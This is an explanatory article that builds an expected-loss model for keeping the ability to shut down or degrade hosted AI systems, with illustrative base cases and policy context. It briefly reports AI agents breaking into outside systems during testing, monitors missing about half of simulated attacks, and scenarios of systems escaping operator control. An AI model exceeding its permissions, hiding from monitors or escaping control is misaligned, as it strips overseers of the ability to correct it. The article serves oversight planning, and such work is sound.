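# Valuing the capability to shut down or degrade AI systems: expected-loss and cost-benefit analysis

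## What it means to hold a shutdown capability in reserve

A company that runs an AI system for other people can usually stop it, slow it down or remove some of its functions. Being able to do this at short notice costs money, because engineers have to build and test the controls and someone with the authority to use them has to be on call. A standby capability is this combination of controls, authority and staff, kept ready whether or not anyone ever uses it. Its value is the harm it is expected to prevent, minus the costs of maintaining it, using it and using it by mistake. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI, so anyone who wants one has to borrow methods from fields like fire protection, where people have long paid for equipment they hope not to use.

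Whether to hold a shutdown capability in reserve became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out many steps with little supervision) from several developers broke into outside computer systems during testing, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. In July, two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, which would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

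### The range of actions

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, loaded onto specialized processors in a data centre. When a customer types a question, it travels to those machines, which compute a reply and send it back. A system that works this way is called hosted. Hosting makes control possible because every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and whoever runs them can refuse, delay or alter requests and replies.

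Anyone can download an open-weight model, and once copies are on other people's computers, there is no central machine to turn off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, calls restrictions on such models largely unenforceable and excludes the models from its scope. Any estimate of what a shutdown capability is worth is likewise limited to models that are not open-weight.

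For hosted systems, the mildest action is to slow the system, for instance by capping how many requests a user may send per hour. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which this matters. A developer raises its hourly limit, agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become useful, and someone uses a fleet of them against the government of a small country. The developer then restores the old limit for most customers but keeps the higher one for a few whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services, which it had listed in advance.

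A developer can also block particular accounts, or block everyone outside an approved list. It can disable an ability for all users, for example by filtering out replies that look like malware or by stopping the model from browsing the web and operating other software. Or it can send requests to an earlier version of the model. All of these measures degrade the system, meaning that it keeps running but more slowly, for fewer users, with fewer abilities or on an older version.

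Halting a system means stopping it from running at all. In a suspension, the halt is temporary, and the developer refuses every request until it has found and fixed the fault. A complete stop has no set end date and can go as far as cutting power to the machines or destroying the files.

Who can do what depends mostly on who runs which machines.

| Action | Developer | Cloud provider | Customer |
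| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the system | Caps requests per hour | Assigns it fewer processors | Limits its own requests |
| Cut off some users | Blocks accounts | Blocks accounts on its own platform | Revokes access for its own staff or agents |
| Disable an ability | Filters replies, removes tools | Blocks the machines' outside connections | Withdraws passwords and tools from its own agents |
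| Return to an earlier version | Reroutes all requests | Reroutes requests on its platform, if it hosts the older version | Selects an older version, if one is still on offer |
| Suspend it | Refuses all requests for a time | Stops serving it for a time | Stops its own agents |
| Stop it entirely | Withdraws the model, deletes files | Cuts power to the machines | Gives up the product, which runs on for everyone else |

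Customers have narrower shutdown capabilities than the other parties. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that lets a company halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, its whole account.

A government normally holds none of these controls itself and has to order someone else to use them. EU authorities have had the power to order a model off the European market since August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). The US government had already caused a shutdown by then with an export control directive, issued on 12 June 2026, that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government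 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Vercel, which resells access to models, then suspended Fable 5 for all users of its gateway, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*), so the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

In this episode, an order aimed at some users left all users without the service, which suggests that fine-grained controls are worth paying for even if a blunt switch would stop the same harm. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers who could switch to one of them had a worse service for three weeks, which is closer to degradation than to a halt. The action was closer to a halt for customers whose products needed Fable 5, because they had no service during that time.

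Some proposals go much further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes shutting down power infrastructure to contain a system that has escaped its operators. These measures are meant for cases where the controls in the table have already failed, and they would cost far more. The standby capability considered here is the ordinary one, for a system that still runs on machines its operators control.

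### Holding, using and pausing

Public debate often conflates keeping the ability to shut a system down, shutting it down, and pausing the development of new models, even though the three have quite different costs.

Holding a shutdown capability in reserve is mostly preparation. O'Brien and colleagues include a study of the likely threats, triggers agreed beforehand, a written plan that names who decides, and fallback arrangements for customers who would otherwise lose service. These preparations don't stop anything by themselves, and they carry a yearly standing cost whether or not an incident occurs.

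A developer with a working shutdown switch may still lack a usable shutdown capability if it has no rule for when to use the switch. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later set a rule for the company's own research. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also told two members of Congress that its engineers were still developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a letter described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown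 capabilities for AI systems*.

Using the capability means halting or degrading a particular system on a particular day. The activation cost falls mostly on the people who relied on the system, and it is zero in any year when the capability isn't used. The bill in the US House of Representatives treats holding the capability and using it as separate legal matters. One subsection would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop their systems, and another would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to act once the Secretary has determined that a serious incident has occurred. A legislature could pass either provision without the other. Senator John Kennedy, quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, wants the companies, not the government, to control the switch. His objection is to who would use it, so it is compatible with a strict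 duty for companies to have one.

Pausing affects models that the public does not have yet. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. That step didn't take away any service people were already using, but it delayed the next one. A House bill introduced in September would impose a far broader pause, barring developers from training or modifying advanced systems, or releasing new ones, until a new federal department had written safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

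People who agree on one of these policies can disagree on the other. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, told a conference in October that slowing AI development was not an option, and that both supported a mandatory shutdown capability. These positions are consistent because the case against a pause depends largely on what competitors, above all China, would do in the meantime, which has little bearing on whether a company should be able to switch off a product it already sells.

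### The losses on each side

A standby capability exists to limit serious harm from a deployed system. Some of that harm comes from people misusing a system that does what they ask. The rest is classed as loss of control, and definitions of that term vary enough to change any estimate based on them.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The bill before the US House of Representatives defines it far more widely, as any case outside structured testing where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An office assistant that rewrote one of its own safety restrictions without permission would seem to qualify, even if an engineer fixed the problem in five minutes. Events that fit the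 wide definition may be fairly common and mostly do little damage, while those that fit the narrow one are rare, possibly enormous, and without any track record. Multiplying a frequency based on the wide definition by a damage figure based on the narrow one would therefore produce a huge but meaningless estimate of expected loss.

An intermediate definition suits a cost calculation better. Under it, loss of control occurs when a system acts outside what its developer or operator intends and control is hard or impossible to regain. This excludes failures that can be repaired in five minutes but includes cases where a prepared operator might do much better than an unprepared one.

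The other side is loss of service, which users and third parties suffer when a system they rely on is halted or degraded. This loss used to be small. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been around long enough for much to depend on it. They expect the problem to grow as customers build models into more of their own products, and they warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. Fable 5's position was different from Tay's, since Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio says that workflows built on a model could be disrupted overnight if it became unavailable, and that a switch triggered too aggressively could itself cause economic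 harm.

### Expected loss, with a sprinkler

Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, usually per year. Cost-benefit analysis totals a measure's benefits and costs in money, for everyone it affects, and compares the two totals. A warehouse sprinkler system shows how the two methods fit together. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a warehouse has a 1% chance of a serious fire in any year. A fire does $5 million of damage without sprinklers and $1 million with them, including water damage. The expected loss is therefore $50,000 a year without sprinklers (1% of $5 million) and $10,000 a year with them, so the averted loss is $40,000 a year. Installation and upkeep cost $15,000 a year. There is also a 0.5% chance each year that the sprinklers go off with no fire and ruin $400,000 of stock, which adds an expected cost of $2,000 a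 year. This is a false activation, and the AI equivalent is a halt when no serious harm was under way. After subtracting the total cost of $17,000 from the averted loss, the sprinklers are worth $23,000 a year.

In most years, a building's sprinklers do nothing. An owner who keeps the building for 30 years has about a 74% chance of never having a serious fire, and so of never needing the sprinklers. They are still worth buying, because the owner has to decide before knowing whether there will be a serious fire. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown capability that nobody ever uses.

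Sprinklers limit a fire's damage but don't prevent the fire. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI policy, comparing prevention to fire-resistant building codes and emergency response to fire escapes. The paper focuses on prevention, whereas a standby shutdown capability is mainly a form of emergency response. An analyst who credits it with preventing all the harm an AI system might do, rather than only the part a halt would cut short, will badly overvalue it.

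The comparison is weaker in two places. First, a warehouse owner whose sprinklers go off too easily mostly damages his own stock, whereas a developer who halts an AI system imposes much of the loss on customers and third parties. Second, the result depends on the assumed 1% yearly chance of a fire. If the chance were 0.3%, the sprinklers would avert only $12,000 a year and the owner would lose $5,000 a year by having them. Insurers can use long records of warehouse fires to determine which figure is more accurate, but no comparable record exists for serious harm from hosted AI systems.

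## The expected-loss calculation, step by step

A sprinkler reacts to heat on its own, so the warehouse estimate needed no terms for people noticing the fire or deciding how to respond. Halting an AI system usually requires people to notice a problem and decide what to do, so an estimate of a standby capability's value has to account for each step at which the response can fail.

### Building the equation

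Without the capability, the expected annual loss is λ·L, where λ is the number of harmful events a year and L is the loss from one event if nobody halts or degrades the system.

The capability averts only part of that loss. Staff or their monitoring software must detect the event early enough to matter (probability d), someone with authority must decide to act (probability a), and the action must work (probability w). By then the event has usually done some damage, so a successful action averts only a share f of L. The expected loss averted per year is therefore λ·d·a·w·f·L.

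Each probability applies only to events that got through the previous step. So a is the chance that someone acts once staff have detected an event, and w is the chance that the action works once someone has taken it.

Each use of the capability also has an activation cost, K. Real events lead to λ·d·a activations a year. The terms w and f play no part here, because customers lose the service whether or not the halt does any good. False activations add another φ a year. With S as the standing cost, the yearly net benefit, N, is:

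N = λ·d·a·w·f·L − (λ·d·a + φ)·K − S

φ counts only activations, so it excludes an alarm that an engineer dismisses in five minutes without touching the service. The only cost of such an alarm is the engineer's time, which S already includes.

### The base case

The base case is an imaginary hosted AI service that many businesses use. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
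| --- | --- | --- |
| λ | Harmful events a year | 0.02 (one in 50 years) |
| d | Chance that staff detect an event in time | 0.5 |
| a | Chance that someone then decides to act | 0.8 |
| w | Chance that the action then works | 0.7 |
| f | Share of the loss that a successful action averts | 0.6 |
| L | Loss from one event without the capability | $50 billion |
| φ | False activations a year | 0.05 (one in 20 years) |
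| K | Activation cost | $1 billion |
| S | Standing cost | $100 million a year |

Without the capability, the expected loss is $1 billion a year (0.02 × $50 billion). Suppose there were 1,000 such events. Staff would detect 500 of them in time, act on 400 and succeed in 280. Each success averts 60% of an event's loss, so the 280 successes together avert as much loss as preventing 168 events completely. The capability therefore averts 16.8% of the expected loss, or $168 million a year.

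Real events lead to 0.008 activations a year, or one every 125 years. False activations add 0.05 a year, for a total of 0.058. At $1 billion each, these activations cost an average of $58 million a year. Subtracting that and the $100 million annual standing cost from the gross benefit of $168 million leaves a net benefit of $10 million a year.

False activations outnumber justified ones by about six to one, and they account for $50 million of the $58 million. Staff could catch more real events by lowering the trigger threshold (the probability of serious harm above which they act), but that would also raise φ. Even with the capability in place, $832 million of the expected loss remains.

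A margin of $10 million is too thin to survive ordinary errors in the inputs. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Averted loss | Cost of activations | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base case) | $168m | $58m | $10m |
| d rises to 0.75 | $252m | $62m | $90m |
| d falls to 0.3 | $101m | $55m | −$54m |
| f falls to 0.3 | $84m | $58m | −$74m |
| L falls to $25 billion | $84m | $58m | −$74m |
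| φ doubles to 0.1 | $168m | $108m | −$40m |
| K doubles to $2 billion | $168m | $116m | −$48m |

Halving f has the same effect as halving L, so how quickly an operator can cut the harm short matters as much as how bad the harm would have been. A small fall in λ would also make the capability cost more than it saves, because λ is only just above the break-even frequency, the rate of events at which the two are equal.

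There is a little published evidence on d. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and Axios reports that half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, while the monitor reliably caught only eight. It therefore caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks in an average trial. The base case breaks even at a d of about 0.47. The attacks were designed for the test and aren't a sample of real incidents, but the results suggest that a d of 0.5 is generous.

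### Why the weakest step matters most

A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. If d is 0.5, then even with instant decisions, a switch that never fails, and a halt that averts all the damage, half the expected loss remains.

The same improvement is also worth more at a weak step than at a strong one. In the base case, adding 0.1 to d raises the net benefit by $32 million, compared with $28 million for f, $24 million for w and $20 million for a. The gain is larger for d than for a because going from 0.5 to 0.6 is an increase of a fifth, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 is an increase of an eighth. If all four improvements cost the same, the developer should start with detection, but they probably don't. Rehearsing a decision takes a few afternoons, whereas building a monitor that catches a system trying to hide is an open research problem.

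If any of the four terms is zero, the benefit is also zero, but most of the cost remains. With a switch that never works, the base case has a net benefit of −$158 million a year. A developer that has never tested its switch could be in this position without knowing it.

### Slowing the system before halting it

In the base case, false activations cost $50 million a year, so making each one cheaper would improve the result. A graded response could do this by having staff slow the system while they investigate and halt it only if the alarm turns out to be real.

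Suppose that slowing the system costs $200 million (a fifth of K), that staff recognize every false alarm at this stage, and that real events go straight to a full halt. False activations then cost $10 million a year instead of $50 million, while real ones still cost $8 million. The net benefit rises from $10 million to $50 million a year, even though the monitor and the switch are unchanged.

Both assumptions are optimistic. Staff slow the system because they don't yet know whether the alarm is real, so the system will also spend time slowed during real events. If the delay cuts f from 0.6 to about 0.46, the gain disappears. How much f would fall depends on how fast the harm develops and how much of it slowing the system prevents. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging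 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With that much warning, half an hour of checking would lose almost none of the benefit, but it could lose most of it if most of the damage came within an hour of the first alarm.

Staff will also misjudge some alarms. If half of the false alarms still end in a full halt, the net benefit falls from $50 million to $30 million. Mistaking real events for false alarms costs more, and doing so for about a quarter of them would cancel the gain. Staff may also slow the system more readily than they would halt it, because slowing it costs less. If they slowed it on false alarms five times as often as they used to halt it, false activations would cost $50 million a year again.

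Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order would have to be proportionate, and officials could have a company limit access, cut computing power or disable an ability before resorting to a full shutdown, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The base case gives some support to this graded approach. One of the bill's triggers is unintended conduct that causes $100 million in damage. On average, a halt averts 42% of an event's loss (w·f), so a halt that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only if the event would otherwise cost more than about $2.4 billion. An incident that has already done $100 million in damage may well reach that level, but officials would need a reason to think so.

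### Where the method comes from

Both halves of the equation come from outside AI. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone who causes an injury is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions was less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* applies this comparison to computer security.

The yearly version comes from US government computing. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) had a section on "annual loss expectancy". The Bureau's *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) set out the full calculation, which multiplies the estimated dollar impact of an event by its estimated yearly frequency, and credited the procedure to Robert Courtney of IBM. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* still teaches it, splitting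 the impact of one incident into the value of the asset and the share of that value lost. The term f is a counterpart to that share, since it measures how much of a loss the operator saves.

The Bureau advised agencies to round impact and frequency to factors of ten. This is precise enough for ranking threats but too coarse for the base case, where raising L from $10 billion to $100 billion changes the net benefit from −$124 million to $178 million. The Bureau expected analysts to refine the figures that mattered when choosing safeguards. For a data centre's tape library, they could check replacement costs, but there is no equivalent check for a serious AI incident.

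Soo Hoo modeled computer security risks using publicly available incident reports and found that the risks justified only the cheapest additional safeguards. He called this conclusion very weak because many security experts thought the reports understated computer crime. Estimates of λ and L based only on AI incidents that companies have disclosed could be too low for the same reason.

Later methods replaced single figures with ranges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. FAIR breaks risk down into how often threats arise, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses are, then simulates many combinations of the three. *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), a blog post, questioned whether breaking a large problem into smaller ones makes the overall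 answer more accurate when people solve the smaller ones by guessing.

In the base case, small errors in the estimates can change whether the net benefit is positive or negative. If d, a, w and f are all 0.1 too high, the true net benefit is −$72 million, and if they are all 0.1 too low, it is $142 million. The breakdown does show which guesses someone could test. A developer can estimate a and w by running drills, and can test d with simulated attacks, as Anthropic did, but it can't run a drill for L.

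The chain of probabilities comes from nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first probabilistic risk assessment of a power reactor. When it was published, no reactor had suffered the kind of accident it analyzed. Norman Rasmussen, the engineer who directed the study, proposed to calculate probabilities for chains of component failures and add them up, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

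His team used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. The averted-loss term is one path through an event tree, on which detection, decision and action all succeed.

The study's reception is a warning to anyone who publishes a figure like N. The NRC's history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), recounts that officials had wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. In another account, NRC historians write that the executive summary presented very low probabilities with an assurance that the limited data didn't support. The commission disavowed the summary after heavy criticism. The method survived, and a major reactor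 accident later restored its reputation. Like those officials, a developer that calculates the value of its own shutdown capability has an interest in the answer.

Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is a poor assumption for large language models, which work in open-ended settings and reach decisions in ways that are hard to inspect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes their modified version of the method, which places risks in bands and records the assumptions behind them instead of deriving exact probabilities from past failures. The framework does not claim to produce anything as precise as a single dollar value for N.

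### Common mistakes in using the equation

An estimate can easily overstate the value of the shutdown capability by counting harm that another safeguard would have stopped. In a worked example from the Bureau's 1979 guideline, one security measure saves $24,000 a year after its own cost and another saves $25,000. Together they save only $31,000 because they protect against many of the same threats, so an agency that already has the second measure gains only $6,000 a year by adding the first.

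L has to be the loss that would occur with every safeguard in place except the shutdown capability. If the victims' own security teams would have prevented a quarter of the damage in the base case, L is $37.5 billion and the net benefit is −$32 million. The Bureau had agencies leave existing safeguards out of their first loss estimates and consider them later, when choosing new ones. An analyst who uses a first-stage estimate as L credits the shutdown capability with harm that existing safeguards already prevent.

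Another mistake is to treat failures as independent when they share a cause. Suppose the developer in the base case adds a second shutdown switch, which also fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both switches fail only 9% of the time, w rises to 0.91, and the net benefit rises by about $50 million a year before subtracting the cost of the second switch. If both switches depend on the same login service and its outages cause all of the failures, w stays at 0.7 and the second switch adds no benefit. Nuclear engineers call failures with a shared cause "common mode failures," and the NRC's 1975 study covers them in a separate appendix.

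The steps of the response can also depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues criticize some FAIR-style models for treating their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. They see an advantage in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. Dependence can raise or lower the value of a shutdown capability. For example, if systems that are easy to detect are also easy to stop, the events that staff act on will be easier to stop than harmful events in general, so w will be higher for them.

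The most damaging mistake is probably to use one average L for very different events. Suppose half of the base case's events are conspicuous, cost $10 billion each and have a d of 0.9, while the other half are well hidden, cost $90 billion each and have a d of 0.1. The average d is still 0.5 and the average L is still $50 billion. But because the capability mostly stops the less costly events, the averted loss is about $60 million a year instead of $168 million, and the net benefit is −$98 million.

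Actual estimates of the loss vary far more than that. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which values loss-of-control scenarios from the literature, puts an AI system's theft of billions of dollars at $3 billion and human extinction at $543.5 trillion. If about one event in 11,600 were an extinction and all the others were $3 billion thefts, the average loss would be close to the base case's $50 billion. Almost all of that average would come from extinction, and in that scenario the system has very likely escaped the machines its operator controls. If a halt can do nothing in that case, the capability averts about $10 million a year, not $168 million.

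An average also hides whether losses are frequent and small or rare and catastrophic. Soo Hoo's main objection to annual loss expectancy is that both can have the same value, although an organization may be able to tolerate only the small losses. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. An analyst can use this list to draw a curve showing how likely the damage is to exceed any given amount.

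For a shutdown capability, such a list would give each kind of event its own λ, d, a, w, f and L. The analyst would add up the averted losses and the real activations across all the rows, then subtract the false activations and the standing cost once. Kaplan and Garrick also add a row for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The analyst has to judge its probability, starting from the one thing known about these scenarios, that none of them has happened yet.

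## Estimating the harm that would occur without the capability

Most events that would justify halting a widely used AI service have never happened, so other rows in Kaplan and Garrick's table lack a track record, as does the one they reserve for unimagined scenarios. To estimate the yearly frequency of such events (λ) and the loss from each (L), an analyst has to use smaller incidents, expert opinion, hypothetical scenarios and the fact that nothing on that scale has happened yet.

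In the base case, each 0.01 added to λ improves the result by $80 million a year, so an analyst who can only narrow λ to between 0.01 and 0.03 can't tell whether the capability is worth having.

### Counting incidents

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near misses. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so including them provides more data. But to estimate λ, an analyst has to multiply the incident count by the share of incidents that become serious.

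Suppose the service in the base case has 60 recorded incidents a year, and one in 3,000 grows into a $50 billion event. Then λ is 0.02, as before. If the true share is one in 1,000, λ is 0.06 and the net benefit is $330 million a year. If it is one in 10,000, λ is 0.006 and there is a net loss of $102 million a year. Nobody can measure this share until several incidents have escalated.

The records also mix very different systems. Many of the harms in CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* involve single-purpose systems, so they are poor evidence of the harm a general-purpose agent with access to other software might cause. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are more relevant, but there have been only a handful, and they happened during testing.

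Past incidents are more helpful for estimating L. A data breach cost the credit firm Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements, according to Surnow, in *Who Pays?*. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. (A theft is partly a transfer, so an analysis that covers everyone has to decide whether the thieves' gain counts.)

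Accidents can cost more than attacks. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers across many industries, and staff had to repair them by hand. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) puts the cost at more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. The base case's L of $50 billion is nearly four times the worldwide figure. An analyst could defend that value by describing an AI failure that spreads as widely as the CrowdStrike crash but takes four times as long to repair, and by assuming that the cost grows in proportion to the repair time.

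### Asking experts

Expert elicitation means asking informed people for probabilities and combining their answers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was above 10%.

To turn such an answer into a yearly rate, an analyst has to choose a time period. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 2,000 a year, while over 20 years it is about one in 400. The survey question covers only the worst outcome, so the answers provide no frequency for the $50 billion events in the base case, which could be far more common.

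A Delphi study is a more structured form of elicitation, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 24 US-based experts. The study asked about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, not about how often harmful events would occur. The same procedure could produce an estimate of λ if experts were asked a specific enough question, such as how many AI incidents costing over $10 billion they expect in the next ten years.

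The answers would probably vary widely, so the result would depend heavily on how the analyst combines them. Suppose five experts put λ at one in 10,000, one in 1,000, one in 200, one in 50 and one in 10. The base case has a net loss of $110 million a year at the median, 0.005, but a net benefit of $52 million a year at the mean, about 0.025. An analyst who trusts all five equally should use the mean, because expected loss is itself an average. But the highest estimate accounts for 79% of that mean, so the analyst would be relying mostly on one expert.

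### What a clean record shows

A record with no serious events can be used to set an upper limit on λ, the rate of serious events per system-year (one service running for one year). Suppose these events occur at random and at a constant rate in each service. The chance of seeing none in n system-years is then e^(−λn). This chance is about 5% when λ is 3/n and smaller when λ is higher, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on λ.

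If ten comparable services ran for three years without a serious event, those 30 system-years would put an upper limit of 0.1 on the rate of serious events per service per year. That is five times the base case's rate (λ = 0.02), and at that rate the capability would be worth $650 million a year. Ruling out the base case's rate would take 150 system-years without a serious event, and ruling out a rate of one in a million per year would take three million.

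To get a best guess rather than an upper limit, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a judgment about which rates are plausible before looking at the record. If the analyst considers all rates equally plausible, the average λ is 1/n, or 0.033 for the 30 system-years, and the net benefit is $117 million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low rates. It leads to half that λ and a net loss of $17 million. With so little data, the choice of prior determines whether the capability appears worthwhile.

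Even these results rest on assumptions that are too strong. Developers keep replacing models with more capable ones and giving them more permissions, so a year without an event for a chatbot is weak evidence about next year's agents. Services that share a model or cloud provider may also fail together, in which case ten services could provide little more evidence than two or three. The absence of recorded events is also weaker evidence if people would miss some of them. If they would notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

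### Building scenarios and sorting them by severity

A scenario model breaks an imagined disaster into steps. To estimate its frequency, an analyst might suppose that agents on a service try something seriously unauthorized ten times a year, that one attempt in 50 gets past the safeguards, and that operators fail to quickly reverse one in ten of those. Multiplying these gives a λ of 0.02 per year. Some of the steps can be tested, as with the chain of probabilities in the main equation. But a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

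*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, is the broadest attempt to estimate severity. It reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to put a dollar figure on it. The team used existing estimates for the same or very similar events for six of the 12, and made their own rough calculations for the rest. They give a range of $30 billion to $550 trillion, although one of the 12 scenarios, a $3 billion theft, falls below it.

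They then sorted loss of control by degree. A "deviation" is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation.

Stix and colleagues set the $1.4 billion boundary by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment for inflation. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. It used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a much lower boundary would have had the same official basis. A $500 million incident would be only a deviation in this scheme, but it could trigger a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act.

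Bounded loss of control covers harms from $1.4 billion to just short of extinction, so L is uncertain by a factor of several hundred thousand even when the event's class is known. The 12 scenarios can't be used to estimate frequency either. Stix and colleagues don't estimate likelihoods, and they acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

Gruetzemacher classifies incidents by the response they merit instead of by the harm in dollars. Class 0 incidents merit a response no more disruptive than action at a single data centre. In Class 1, authorities restrict critical infrastructure, for example by cutting networks or closing groups of data centres. Class 2 incidents merit a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as the power supply. Gruetzemacher expects such a shutdown to affect billions of people through lost medical care,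 food and water.

His classes point to a harm that belongs in L, the loss without the capability. If a developer can't halt its own system, a government might cut the network instead, which would cause damage of its own. An analyst who counts only what the AI system itself destroys would set L too low.

Consider how the classes might combine in an illustrative service with the same expected loss as the base case.

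| Class | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | 2 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Bounded | 1 in 100 | $30 billion | $300 million |
| Strict | 1 in a million | $500 trillion | $500 million |

The total harm is $1 billion a year, as in the base case, but a deviation does far too little harm to justify a $1 billion halt. If the capability also can't stop a strict event, it can reduce only the $300 million from bounded events. At the base case's success rates, it would avert about $50 million a year rather than $168 million.

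### Losses that keep recurring

Deviations could still add up to a large total. Jackson builds his paper around this possibility, using Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident". Perrow argued that failures in complex, tightly linked systems combine in ways designers don't foresee, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects the same of AI agents working inside systems that are already complex. In earlier work, he and David Frelinger described plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

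Jackson treats these losses as a continuing stream of costs to set against the benefits of AI, and describes four hypothetical futures. All of them assume large benefits, so they differ only in what incidents cost:

- Occasional small incidents take away little of the benefit.
- Larger or more frequent incidents consume most of it.
- Incidents cost slightly more than AI is worth, with damage often spreading to people who didn't cause it.
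- Costs far exceed the benefits, although they stay below the level of human extinction.

The futures have no probabilities or dollar values, and they describe the world as a whole without separating gains and losses by group. They help show when a modest reduction in losses would matter. In Jackson's example, one country or company acquires advanced AI first, and a rival acquires it later but has 5% lower incident costs. In the two middle futures, the rival eventually overtakes the leader.

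Suppose, for example, that AI brings the leader and its rival $100 billion a year each, and that incidents cost the rival 5% less than the leader. If incidents cost the leader $98 billion a year, the leader gains $2 billion a year and the rival $6.9 billion, so the rival would overcome a ten-year head start in about four years. If incidents cost the leader only $10 billion a year, the rival gains just $0.5 billion a year more than the leader and would need 1,800 years to catch up. The rapid catch-up depends on costs being close to benefits, and nobody knows whether they will be.

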